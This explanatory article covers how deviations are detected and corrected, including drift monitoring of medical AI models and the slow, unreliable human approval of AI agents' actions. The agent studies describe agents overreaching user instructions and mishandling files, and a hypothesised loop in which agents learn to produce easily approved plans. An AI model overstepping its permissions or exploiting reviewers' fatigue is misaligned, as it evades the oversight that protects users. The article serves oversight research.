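Hospitals use AI models to read scans, and a model's performance can change when the scanner, the patients or the image processing change. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have tested CUSUM for detecting such changes. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues first simulated a daily performance score with a standard deviation of 0.05 that dropped from 0.86 to 0.83, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. They ran each setting 1,000 times. The last column of the table shows the delay, estimated with the closer approximation, for a chart with the same false-alarm rate but tuned to this shift (k = 0.3).

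| k | Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the drop | Days if tuned to this shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 404 | 26.5 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1,251 | 37 | 28 |
| 1 | 4 | 8,197 | 184 | 39 |
| 1 | 5 | 62,519 | 424 | 50 |

Most of the delay in the bottom two rows comes from the tuning. A chart with k = 1 is meant for shifts of two standard deviations. After a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, its total still tends to fall, and only an unlikely run of readings can push it over the threshold. But tuning requires guessing the size of a deviation before it happens. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that a chart with a small k is slower on large shifts.

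Prathapan and colleagues then used real mammograms from women without cancer and an AI model that had won a cancer-detection competition. They fed the model 100 exams a day, and after 60 days they began passing the images through a noise filter. The model correctly cleared 83.7% of exams before the filter and 87.6% after, a rise of about one and a half standard deviations of the daily figure. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the chart detected the change after 4 days on average, with 990 days between false alarms. The change was an improvement, but a hospital would still want to know that its model's performance had changed.

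In a follow-up, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) report an average delay of up to 5 days in detecting a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, with 293 days between false alarms. Lorden's formula also gives 5 days (ln 293 ÷ 1.125). With 40 samples a day and suitable settings, they expect almost no false alarms in 60 days.

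A drop in a daily average can be detected sooner when the average covers more patients, because it then varies less from day to day. Four times as many exams a day halve its standard deviation, so the same drop is twice as large relative to the scatter and takes about a quarter as many days to detect. The total number of exams needed stays about the same, so a small clinic exposes about as many patients to a faulty model as a large hospital does before finding the fault, but over a longer period.

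The FDA has turned this into a tool called AIM-CU. The user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool computes the chart's settings and the expected delay in detecting a given change in performance (Prathapan, 2025). A hospital can then check, before deploying a model, whether it could detect a dangerous drop soon enough. The published tests used abrupt changes that the researchers introduced, but a gradual decline would take longer to detect because it starts small.

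### Catching a language model as it starts to make things up

A detection delay of days would be useless for a language model whose answer the user reads as it is being written. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) defines the change to detect as the point where such a model stops being faithful to its source documents and starts inventing things. The readings are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. Human annotators marked the invented passages in 2,700 test answers, of which 943 contained at least one.

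Each detector received 33 measurements per token, such as the probability the language model had assigned to the token and whether the text followed from the source. A linear detector scored each token separately. A learned detector used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, and fed its scores into a CUSUM total. Itkin set both detectors to raise one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

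In the cases they caught, the learned detector took 11.5 tokens on average and the linear one took 31. The Lorden bound, the theoretical limit on detection speed, was 1.3 tokens (ln 100 ÷ 3.5), so the learned detector was about nine times slower. The learned detector caught only 24% of cases and the linear one only 31%. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens across the detectors.

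Even these results depend on allowing frequent false alarms. The answers were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one in every fault-free answer. Invented passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical passage had already ended by the time the learned detector raised its alarm.

The learned detector was faster mostly because it scored individual tokens better. A nonlinear detector that scored each token separately took 18 tokens to detect a deviation, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the linear detector. Adding up the scores across tokens saved another 4.5 tokens, and the remaining difference was within the noise.

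Itkin attributes most of the gap between the actual detection delay and the bound to lost information. The 33 measurements carried an estimated 3.5 units of information per token about the change, but the learned score captured only 0.78, which alone makes detection 4.5 times slower. Recalibrating the score could not help, and neither an extra measurement nor a different training objective made detection faster.

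The bound is rough. Itkin's estimate of 3.5 units relies on a simple model of the data, and another method gave 2.8, or 1.6 tokens. Neighbouring tokens also overlap in what they reveal, so the true minimum is probably higher still. A higher minimum would make the real gap smaller than reported, although Itkin concludes from the overlap that it is at least as large. The low catch rate doesn't depend on the bound and is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a detector, though it comes from a single collection of texts.

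### Late outcomes, a moving baseline and trust

If doctors take 30 days to confirm a diagnosis, a CUSUM chart of the model's errors detects every deviation 30 days late. For some predictions, nobody ever learns the truth. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) suggests tracking the model's stated confidence when there is no feedback. Prathapan and colleagues (2026) charted the share of scans that the AI classified as negative, which is available immediately and requires no diagnosis. Such substitutes can be misleading. For example, the share of negative scans also changes when healthier patients come in, and it can stay the same while the model misses more cancers and produces more false positives.

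The normal state may also be unknown or change over time. Every chart needs a period of normal operation for estimating the average and the scatter. If the system is already deviating during that period, the deviation becomes part of the baseline. The baseline can also drift later for harmless reasons. Heinrichs points out that with enough data a monitor will detect even a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which is too small to be worth fixing. He therefore raises an alarm only when the evidence shows a deviation larger than a tolerated amount, say one percentage point. This avoids pointless alarms, but the monitor can't flag a slow decline until it exceeds that tolerance.

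The baseline also moves when developers keep retraining the model. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which retraining delayed the typical alarm after a large shift by 80 patients. After a small shift, the alarm came in fewer than half the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model. A missed alarm does little harm in those cases.

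Feng and colleagues also tested their method on a model that predicted nausea after surgery, using past records from a San Francisco hospital. Monitoring started in December 2019. The chart began to climb in May 2020, during the pandemic, and crossed the alarm limit late that year, so detection probably took about half a year. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and was operating on a different mix of patients, and either change could explain the shift. But the researchers had set the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 20%, so the alarm alone is not strong evidence that the model had deteriorated.

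Users' trust in a model can make its errors harder to detect. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to develop septic shock, the doctor gives antibiotics, and no shock follows. Either the warning was wrong or the treatment worked, and an overseer can't tell which from the record. The overseer can avoid this problem by checking only the patients who received no extra treatment. But the more doctors trust the model, the fewer high-risk patients remain in that group.

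Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, simulated three levels of trust in a model that deteriorated most for high-risk patients. More trust generally meant later detection. At the highest level of trust, one method never detected the change because it gave extra weight to the kinds of patients who rarely went untreated. Their 2022 simulations show that the effect of trust depends on which patients the errors affect. When the model deteriorated equally for high-risk and low-risk patients, trust made little difference and may even have sped up detection, because the problem was visible in the untreated low-risk patients.

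Before relying on such monitoring, a hospital should therefore ask which patients a failing model would misjudge. If doctors always treat these patients, Feng and colleagues suggest collecting extra data, for example by withholding the model's advice for randomly selected patients where this is ethical. The hospital would then detect a failing model sooner, but the selected patients would go without the model's help while it works well.

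## Why do human overseers notice deviations late?

Human overseers notice deviations late for different reasons at different time scales. Within seconds, they need time to perceive a change and work out what is happening. Over minutes and hours, their attention declines, they come to rely on automation that usually works, or they receive more alarms than they can read. Over months and years, they get used to deviations that have done no harm. A louder warning may help a driver respond a second sooner, but it won't help an organisation that has come to regard the deviation as normal.

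### Seconds: perceiving a change and taking over

*Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology that measured how quickly people notice a change in the system they are controlling. Six students used a stick to make the pitch of a simulated aircraft follow a moving target. At first, the stick's position roughly determined how fast the pitch changed. At a moment that varied between runs, the controls switched so that the stick's position determined the pitch's acceleration instead, which is harder to control. The students pressed a button when they noticed the change.

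Over 96 runs, the median delay was 6.6 seconds. The students pressed the button too early three times and missed the change once. Pressing a button takes only 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, so most of the delay was time spent perceiving the change. The students had practised with the change and were looking for it, so an overseer who doesn't expect one will probably take longer.

Just after the switch, the tracking errors still look like ordinary ones. van Ham and colleagues traced each button press to an error that was unusually large or growing unusually fast, at about two to six times the normal standard deviation. A rule that signals a change at 3.9 standard deviations matched the students best, although it signalled too early in 9% of runs and missed the change in 11.5%. This rule resembles the single-reading rule from the previous section, which is slow to detect small changes. The researchers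 did not test whether a rule that adds up evidence, such as CUSUM, would match people better.

An overseer who isn't steering has more to do before they can intervene. When a self-driving car hands back control, the driver has to get ready physically, visually and mentally, as Wang, Parikh and Jeon describe in *Using Multilevel Hidden Markov Models to Understand Driver Hazard Avoidance*. That can mean putting down a phone, finding the pedals, looking at the road and understanding why the car needs help.

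Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected average takeover times from 129 studies. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the start of the event that requires a takeover, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, so it includes both the detection delay and the start of the correction. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, according to a later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*.

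Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rose together, so a situation that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

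Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the study, acknowledge in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A driver can also grab the wheel quickly without having understood the road, and Martens and Zhang note that their analysis measured the time to take over, not how well drivers did it.

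Some cars give drivers too little warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both warnings are shorter than the fastest average takeover in any of the 129 studies, so they would do little to help a driver who wasn't already watching the road.

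### Minutes and hours: vigilance, complacency and alarms

Within half an hour, people watching for rare events begin to miss more of them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for Britain's Royal Air Force because radar operators seemed to miss submarines late in their watches. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his experiment, in which participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial one step per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour.

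Participants had only a moment to see a double jump, but a wrong number stays on a pump display, so an inattentive nurse may still see it on the next look. When a deviation lasts, poor vigilance therefore mostly delays detection. Having little to do doesn't seem to help the overseer either. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite evidence that low workload also makes people perform worse.

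Complacency is a different problem, in which people turn their attention elsewhere because the automation usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and fixed most malfunctions. Participants had to catch the ones it missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low.

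In a second experiment, watching the gauges was the participants' only task, and they caught nearly all the failures. The earlier misses therefore evidently came from how participants divided their attention. Dividing it that way may have been sensible, since the steering always needed attention and the gauges seldom did. But it means an overseer with other work is least likely to be watching when a steady, familiar system fails.

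Too many alarms can delay detection even when everyone is paying attention. In 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed several hours of trouble in the plant. The British Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can notice an alarm, understand it, decide what to do and act that quickly. The sensors had detected important problems in time, but the operators missed those warnings among the other alarms.

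Airline crews miss most deviations from procedure, even with two trained pilots, checklists and a formal duty to monitor. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Dismukes and Berman observed crews from the cockpit's spare seat on 60 ordinary flights. They recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, and the crews caught about 18% of them. Monitoring failures, such as a missing or late callout, made up 391 of the deviations.

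Most of these deviations had no consequences, so the 18% doesn't measure how often crews catch dangerous ones. A pilot may also notice a colleague's deviation but be reluctant to mention it. Still, an ordinary flight evidently contains many deviations that nobody corrects, and a crew that lands safely gets little sign of them.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline of the crash in its 2019 report.

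| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down, away from the road |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision, but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
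| 0.2 | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h |

The software predicted the collision 4.4 seconds after it first detected Herzberg. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second wait to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, which is the trade-off from the previous section. Here the wait used up nearly all the remaining time.

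Uber relied on the operator to make up for such delays. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A rough calculation supports this. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was doing about 71 km/h and she was about 110 metres away. A driver with the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds would have travelled 54 metres before braking, and hard braking on a dry road would have taken roughly another 28. That leaves almost 30 metres to spare, though in the dark a person might have seen her later than the radar did.

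The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her phone during much of the trip. The NTSB also faulted Uber for doing too little about operator complacency. Uber had recently reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. A second person might have been watching the road, though people sometimes check less carefully when somebody else is checking too.

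The operator's phone use was itself a deviation that someone could have detected. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber's managers rarely looked at the recordings. The operator had only a few seconds to notice the car's mistake, but if operators often used their phones, managers could have had weeks to notice.

### Months and years: getting used to deviations

Overseers can also notice a deviation promptly but later stop seeing it as a deviation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

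The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with two rubber O-rings to seal each joint. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. Vaughan describes a sequence that then repeated itself over the following years:

1. A flight produces a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
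2. The engineers officially acknowledge that the risk is higher than they had thought.
3. They investigate. Their tests indicate that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and that the second ring would hold if the first one failed.
4. They officially accept the risk, so this amount of damage now counts as expected.
5. The shuttle flies again and returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement.

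The next time the engineers found damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. In 1985, they found that a first ring had failed to seal and that gas had eroded the second ring behind it. NASA formally restricted further launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction for each flight.

The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete. Gas had leaked past a booster O-ring on a cold flight, but also on a warm one. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves and withdrew the advice.

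In Vaughan's account, the engineers followed NASA's procedures, and no one knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each decision looked reasonable next to the one before. After accepting the damage so many times, they found it hard to argue that it had suddenly become unacceptable.

The shuttle programme's 24 flights before Challenger's last were weak evidence of safety, as is a hospital ward's year without injuries. Even if each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the programme would have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

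In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why deviations tend to build up in one direction. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third.

Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overwork. People vary their methods from day to day and keep the variants that save money or effort. Both pressures move the work closer to the point where accidents happen. Safety campaigns counteract this, but the pressure from costs and workload never stops.

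The boundary is also hard to see, especially where there are several layers of protection. If one nurse skips the pump's drug library, no harm follows as long as the order is right and a colleague checks the setting, so the nurse saves time and gets no warning. The colleague may meanwhile have stopped checking because the library is supposed to catch such errors. Each shortcut is safe only while the other protection works, and neither nurse can see how much that protection has weakened.

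One objection to both accounts is that drift is much easier to see in hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told the ending judged it to have been more likely all along than the others did. Someone who knows that Challenger was lost will similarly read the O-ring reports as obvious warnings.

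Engineers on any complex project find anomalies, analyse them and accept some. Most of those projects don't end in disaster, and few people write books about them. Vaughan reduced the effect of hindsight by reconstructing from documents what the engineers knew at each point, but she still chose a case that had ended badly. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had grown used to foam hitting the shuttle during launch, also fits her account, but it is another case that ended badly. Rasmussen's boundary is even harder to test, because nobody can locate it until an accident happens.

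Both accounts probably describe a real process, but they are of limited use for predicting which accepted deviation will be fatal. Measuring overseers' behaviour over time, before any accident, would give better evidence.

### People who approve the actions of AI agents

Recent research on AI agents has produced some measurements of this kind. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, such as editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking an action that could do damage, so the user becomes the overseer.

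*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with AI agents weakens people's ability to oversee them in two ways. The first is "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. The second is loss of skill, in which people who let agents do the work get less practice at it and become worse at spotting mistakes. The paper takes a position and reviews existing research, but reports no new experiment. Several recent studies have measured how people approve agents' work.

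*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so even reviewers who found a fault tended to find it later.

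Reviewers may reasonably have approved more of the agents' code because the agents improved. Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and approvals of human-written code in these projects fell over the same months. But reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, but acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They recorded a drift without waiting for an accident, but can't show that it increased risk.

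A study with planted errors avoids that problem because the researchers know which actions are bad. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes one. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

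These catch rates imply a delay in detection. If an agent kept proposing dangerous commands and the user had an independent 13.6% chance of catching each one, the first catch would come at about the seventh command on average. With a 5% chance, it would come at the twentieth.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Unless the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized, the fall from 17% to 5% might partly reflect differences between testers who get through 50 prompts and those who stop earlier. But even 17% is low, and fatigue is unlikely to explain it so early in a session.

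Much of the delay may occur because approval prompts don't show overseers what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

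Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
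| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Adding information cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%, but each decision took more than twice as long. When the combined effect was spelled out, the unsafe approval rate was 24.2%, though the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. The volunteers knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests were bad. A real user who sees one bad request in a thousand has much less reason to look closely, so catch rates in real use are probably lower.

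Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether fewer prompts would help. In a simulated day, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, spending about eight seconds on each, and approved 40.3% of the seven overreaching actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group faced only 11 prompts on average, but 60% of the overreaching actions went through, mostly because participants chose "ask" and then approved them.

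If the number of prompts were the main problem, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. However, the sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter. Yan also assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising. Some approvals were probably not mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many people might welcome, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

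Outside experiments, many users switch off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions, so they can detect a deviation only after the agent has acted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that human review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with the prompts off.

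These studies support the first half of Mitchell and colleagues' argument, since they found that people approve a large share of bad actions and may get worse as the prompts pile up. The evidence for loss of skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older kinds of automation, developers' reports that they feel distant from the code they review, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures whether people become worse at finding agents' mistakes after supervising them for a year.

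They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even rarer. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't measure it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as users learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in agents' work and comparing how many the same overseers catch without help before and after a year of supervising.

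## After a deviation is noticed, when should the response be coaching and when replacement?

An overseer who recognises a dangerous deviation should usually stop the risky work first and look into the cause afterwards. Stopping takes seconds or minutes, while coaching or replacing someone takes days or longer, and harm could occur at any time during that period. Once the person is off the task, coaching is often a good choice, as long as somebody checks that it has worked before they return. If the person has to stay on the task during coaching, a quick replacement is usually safer. In practice, overseers often delay acting after they notice a deviation.

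### Why overseers hesitate

Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, divides a copilot's response to a failing captain into six steps, and a copilot can get stuck at any of them. The copilot notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, judges how dangerous it is, chooses how to intervene, starts to intervene and takes command of the aircraft.

One reason is that pilots make many harmless errors, so a copilot can easily put a captain's clumsy flying down to a lack of recent practice. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), quotes a copilot whose captain twice descended through the altitude they had been cleared to. The copilot made the required calls and told the captain that they were going too low. The captain corrected slowly, and the aircraft ended up 400 feet too low once and 500 feet the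 other time. Because he eventually responded, it must have been hard to tell whether he was ill, tired or just flying badly.

Rank makes it harder to correct a deviation. Besco, a psychologist and retired airline captain, warns that copilots will keep quiet for fear of reprisal unless the airline's top management backs them. A long-standing American Airlines rule required copilots to speak up if they believed the aircraft was in danger, however often the captain ignored them, and barred the captain from ordering them to stop.

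But that rule only required copilots to speak, and the captain could still disregard them. A captain could say "I've got it" to take the controls and everyone understood, but in 1990 copilots had no equivalent that all airlines accepted. Besco wanted a phrase as clear as a fighter pilot's "Break Hard Right", which the lead pilot obeys without discussion.

Sometimes the person with the crucial information has no authority. In 1989, the pilots of a Boeing 737 in Britain shut down the wrong engine. The cabin crew had seen flames from the other one, but nobody told the pilots, and the aircraft crashed.

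Overseers also hesitate because an unnecessary intervention can do harm. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes by itself. For the warning:

chance of preventing the accident = chance that the car recognises the danger × chance that it recognises that the driver isn't braking × chance that the driver acts on the warning

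Automatic braking removes the last factor, so it prevents more accidents. However, both cars sometimes react to a danger that isn't there. A false warning is a nuisance, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers act on 80% of warnings and that an accident is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. For every real danger, automatic braking prevents 0.2 more accidents than a warning does, which is as much harm as 20 needless stops would cause. Braking is therefore better than a warning as long as more than one in 21 of the dangers the car detects is real. This calculation assumes that false warnings do no harm and that drivers won't switch off a car that keeps stopping needlessly, which they probably would.

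Some responses fall between warning and taking over. If a driver begins to steer into the path of a faster car, the steering wheel can stiffen, but the driver can still override it by pushing harder. Inagaki and Sheridan call this "soft protection". With "hard protection", the car ignores the driver's steering for a while.

### What an overseer needs in order to act

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cover many of the same obstacles in a framework for people who oversee AI systems. They ask whether the overseer can act and whether a suitable action exists.

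To act, an overseer needs authority, the relevant skills, willingness to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with any other overseers. The copilot of the captain who flew too low had the skills and knew the altitude was wrong, but probably lacked the authority or willingness to take the controls.

A suitable action has to address the current risk. Its feasibility depends on the time and effort it takes, its cost, and the harm it could do if the overseer is wrong. For example, a radiologist who sees that an AI tool has misread a scan can correct that patient's report. If the tool keeps making the same error, somebody has to suspend or retrain it. A radiologist who can't do either needs a quick way to reach someone who can, and the time this takes is part of the correction delay.

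Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. They tried the framework in four fields and found it useful for clarifying who was responsible for what. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not test whether overseers who use the framework intervene sooner.

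### When one pilot has to take over from another

Aviation has better evidence on intervention because airlines can rehearse it in simulators. In a "subtle incapacitation", a pilot looks well and may keep working the controls but performs badly, for example because of a mild seizure. Harper, Kidera and Cullen simulated such cases with airline crews. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *In-flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (2005), the other crew members took 1.5 minutes on average to notice, and a quarter of the sessions ended in a crash. ICAO's chapter treats the first and last three minutes of a one-hour flight as critical, so a 1.5-minute delay can take up half of a critical phase.

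ICAO's chapter describes 81 simulated incapacitations, some obvious and some subtle, which showed that pilots needed a way to detect subtle cases earlier and an organised plan for handling them. The "two communication" rule was developed for detection. Under this rule, a pilot should strongly suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one message about a significant deviation from procedure or from the planned flight path.

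The rule is easy to misremember as an order to take over after two unanswered challenges. Strictly, it only tells the pilot when to become suspicious. Taking over belongs to the plan that follows:

1. Keep control of the aircraft.
2. Have the cabin crew look after the incapacitated pilot, preferably away from the flight deck.
3. Reorganise the cockpit and land safely.

The rule saves time by limiting how long a pilot can remain in doubt. If two pilots exchange routine calls every 30 seconds and one falls silent, two calls will go unanswered within a minute, which is sooner than the average crew noticed the problem in the early simulations. ICAO's chapter calls the rule effective but reports no trial of the rule on its own.

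Chapman (1984) ran a much larger study, simulating more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical moments. In 500 of them, the aircraft also had a major technical failure, and observers judged that eight (1.6%) would have ended in an accident. In the other 800, two (0.25%) would have. Taking over is evidently harder when the second pilot is already handling another emergency.

A crash rate of 0.25% is one hundredth of the 25% that Harper and colleagues found. ICAO had begun requiring incapacitation training in the 1970s, which may explain part of the improvement. But Chapman's crews knew that somebody would become incapacitated during each exercise, so they had much less doubt to overcome. On the other hand, some of the crews that crashed in the earlier study said they wouldn't have let it happen in a real aircraft.

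ICAO's chapter allows for this foreknowledge by assuming that one in 100 incapacitations at a critical moment causes a fatal accident, instead of one in 400. It also assumes that only a tenth of flight time is critical, since at cruising altitude the second pilot has plenty of time to take over. Multiplying these gives one fatal accident per 1,000 incapacitations. Current medical limits for pilots depend on this figure. ALPA, a pilots' union with an interest in keeping two pilots, makes this point in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) when discussing proposals to let one pilot fly alone during cruise.

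Records of real flights are encouraging but sparse. Of 17 airline pilots reported to have died on duty between 1961 and 1968, five were on flights that ended in accidents. On US scheduled airlines from 1993 to 1998, five pilots died in the cockpit and none of the aircraft was damaged. Training has probably reduced the risk (ICAO's chapter says "undoubtedly"), but five deaths are too few to show it. If the accident rate had stayed at five in 17, there would still have been an 18% chance that none of the five later flights had an accident.

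Partial failures may be more dangerous than complete ones. In the study in the Flight Safety Foundation's digest, 39 US airline pilots became unable to do any of their duties between 1993 and 1998, and none of these cases led to an accident. Another 11 were impaired but could still do some of their work, and two of those cases led to accidents. One accident involved a pilot wearing unsuitable contact lenses, and the other involved a tired crew. With so few cases, chance could partly explain the difference. Impairments may also be more likely to enter the records when an accident draws attention to them.

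The second pilot's task is easiest when the sick pilot recognises the problem and hands over. Otherwise, the second pilot has to identify the failure and take control without confirmation (Reston, Vasquez and colleagues, 2022, *Pilot Medical Monitoring*). The hardest case is a captain who is confused or obstinate but physically able and still talking. According to ICAO's chapter, training seems to work less well for mental incapacitation than for physical incapacitation. African Pilot (2025) reports that a new guidance paper calls for mandatory classroom and simulator training on incapacitation, including subtle signs such as an unusual silence or a missed checklist item.

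### From a prompt to a replacement

A takeover ends the immediate danger, but the captain may fly again tomorrow. The table lists corrections roughly from the fastest and most temporary to the slowest and most permanent. The times are rough estimates for people, and the last column gives the nearest machine equivalent.

| Correction | When it reduces risk | How its failure shows | For a machine |
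|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Within seconds, if the person responds | No response, or a wrong one | Send a corrected instruction |
| Take over | Within seconds or minutes | The deviation continues, or two people fight over the controls | Override or halt it |
| Restrict duties | Within hours | The deviation appears in the remaining duties | Limit it to certain cases |
| Coach | Over days or months | The deviation comes back | Adjust its instructions or settings |
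| Retrain | Over weeks or months | The person fails a test, or passes it and then lapses at work | Retrain it on new data |
| Replace | Once a competent successor starts | The successor deviates too | Roll back to an earlier version, or withdraw it |

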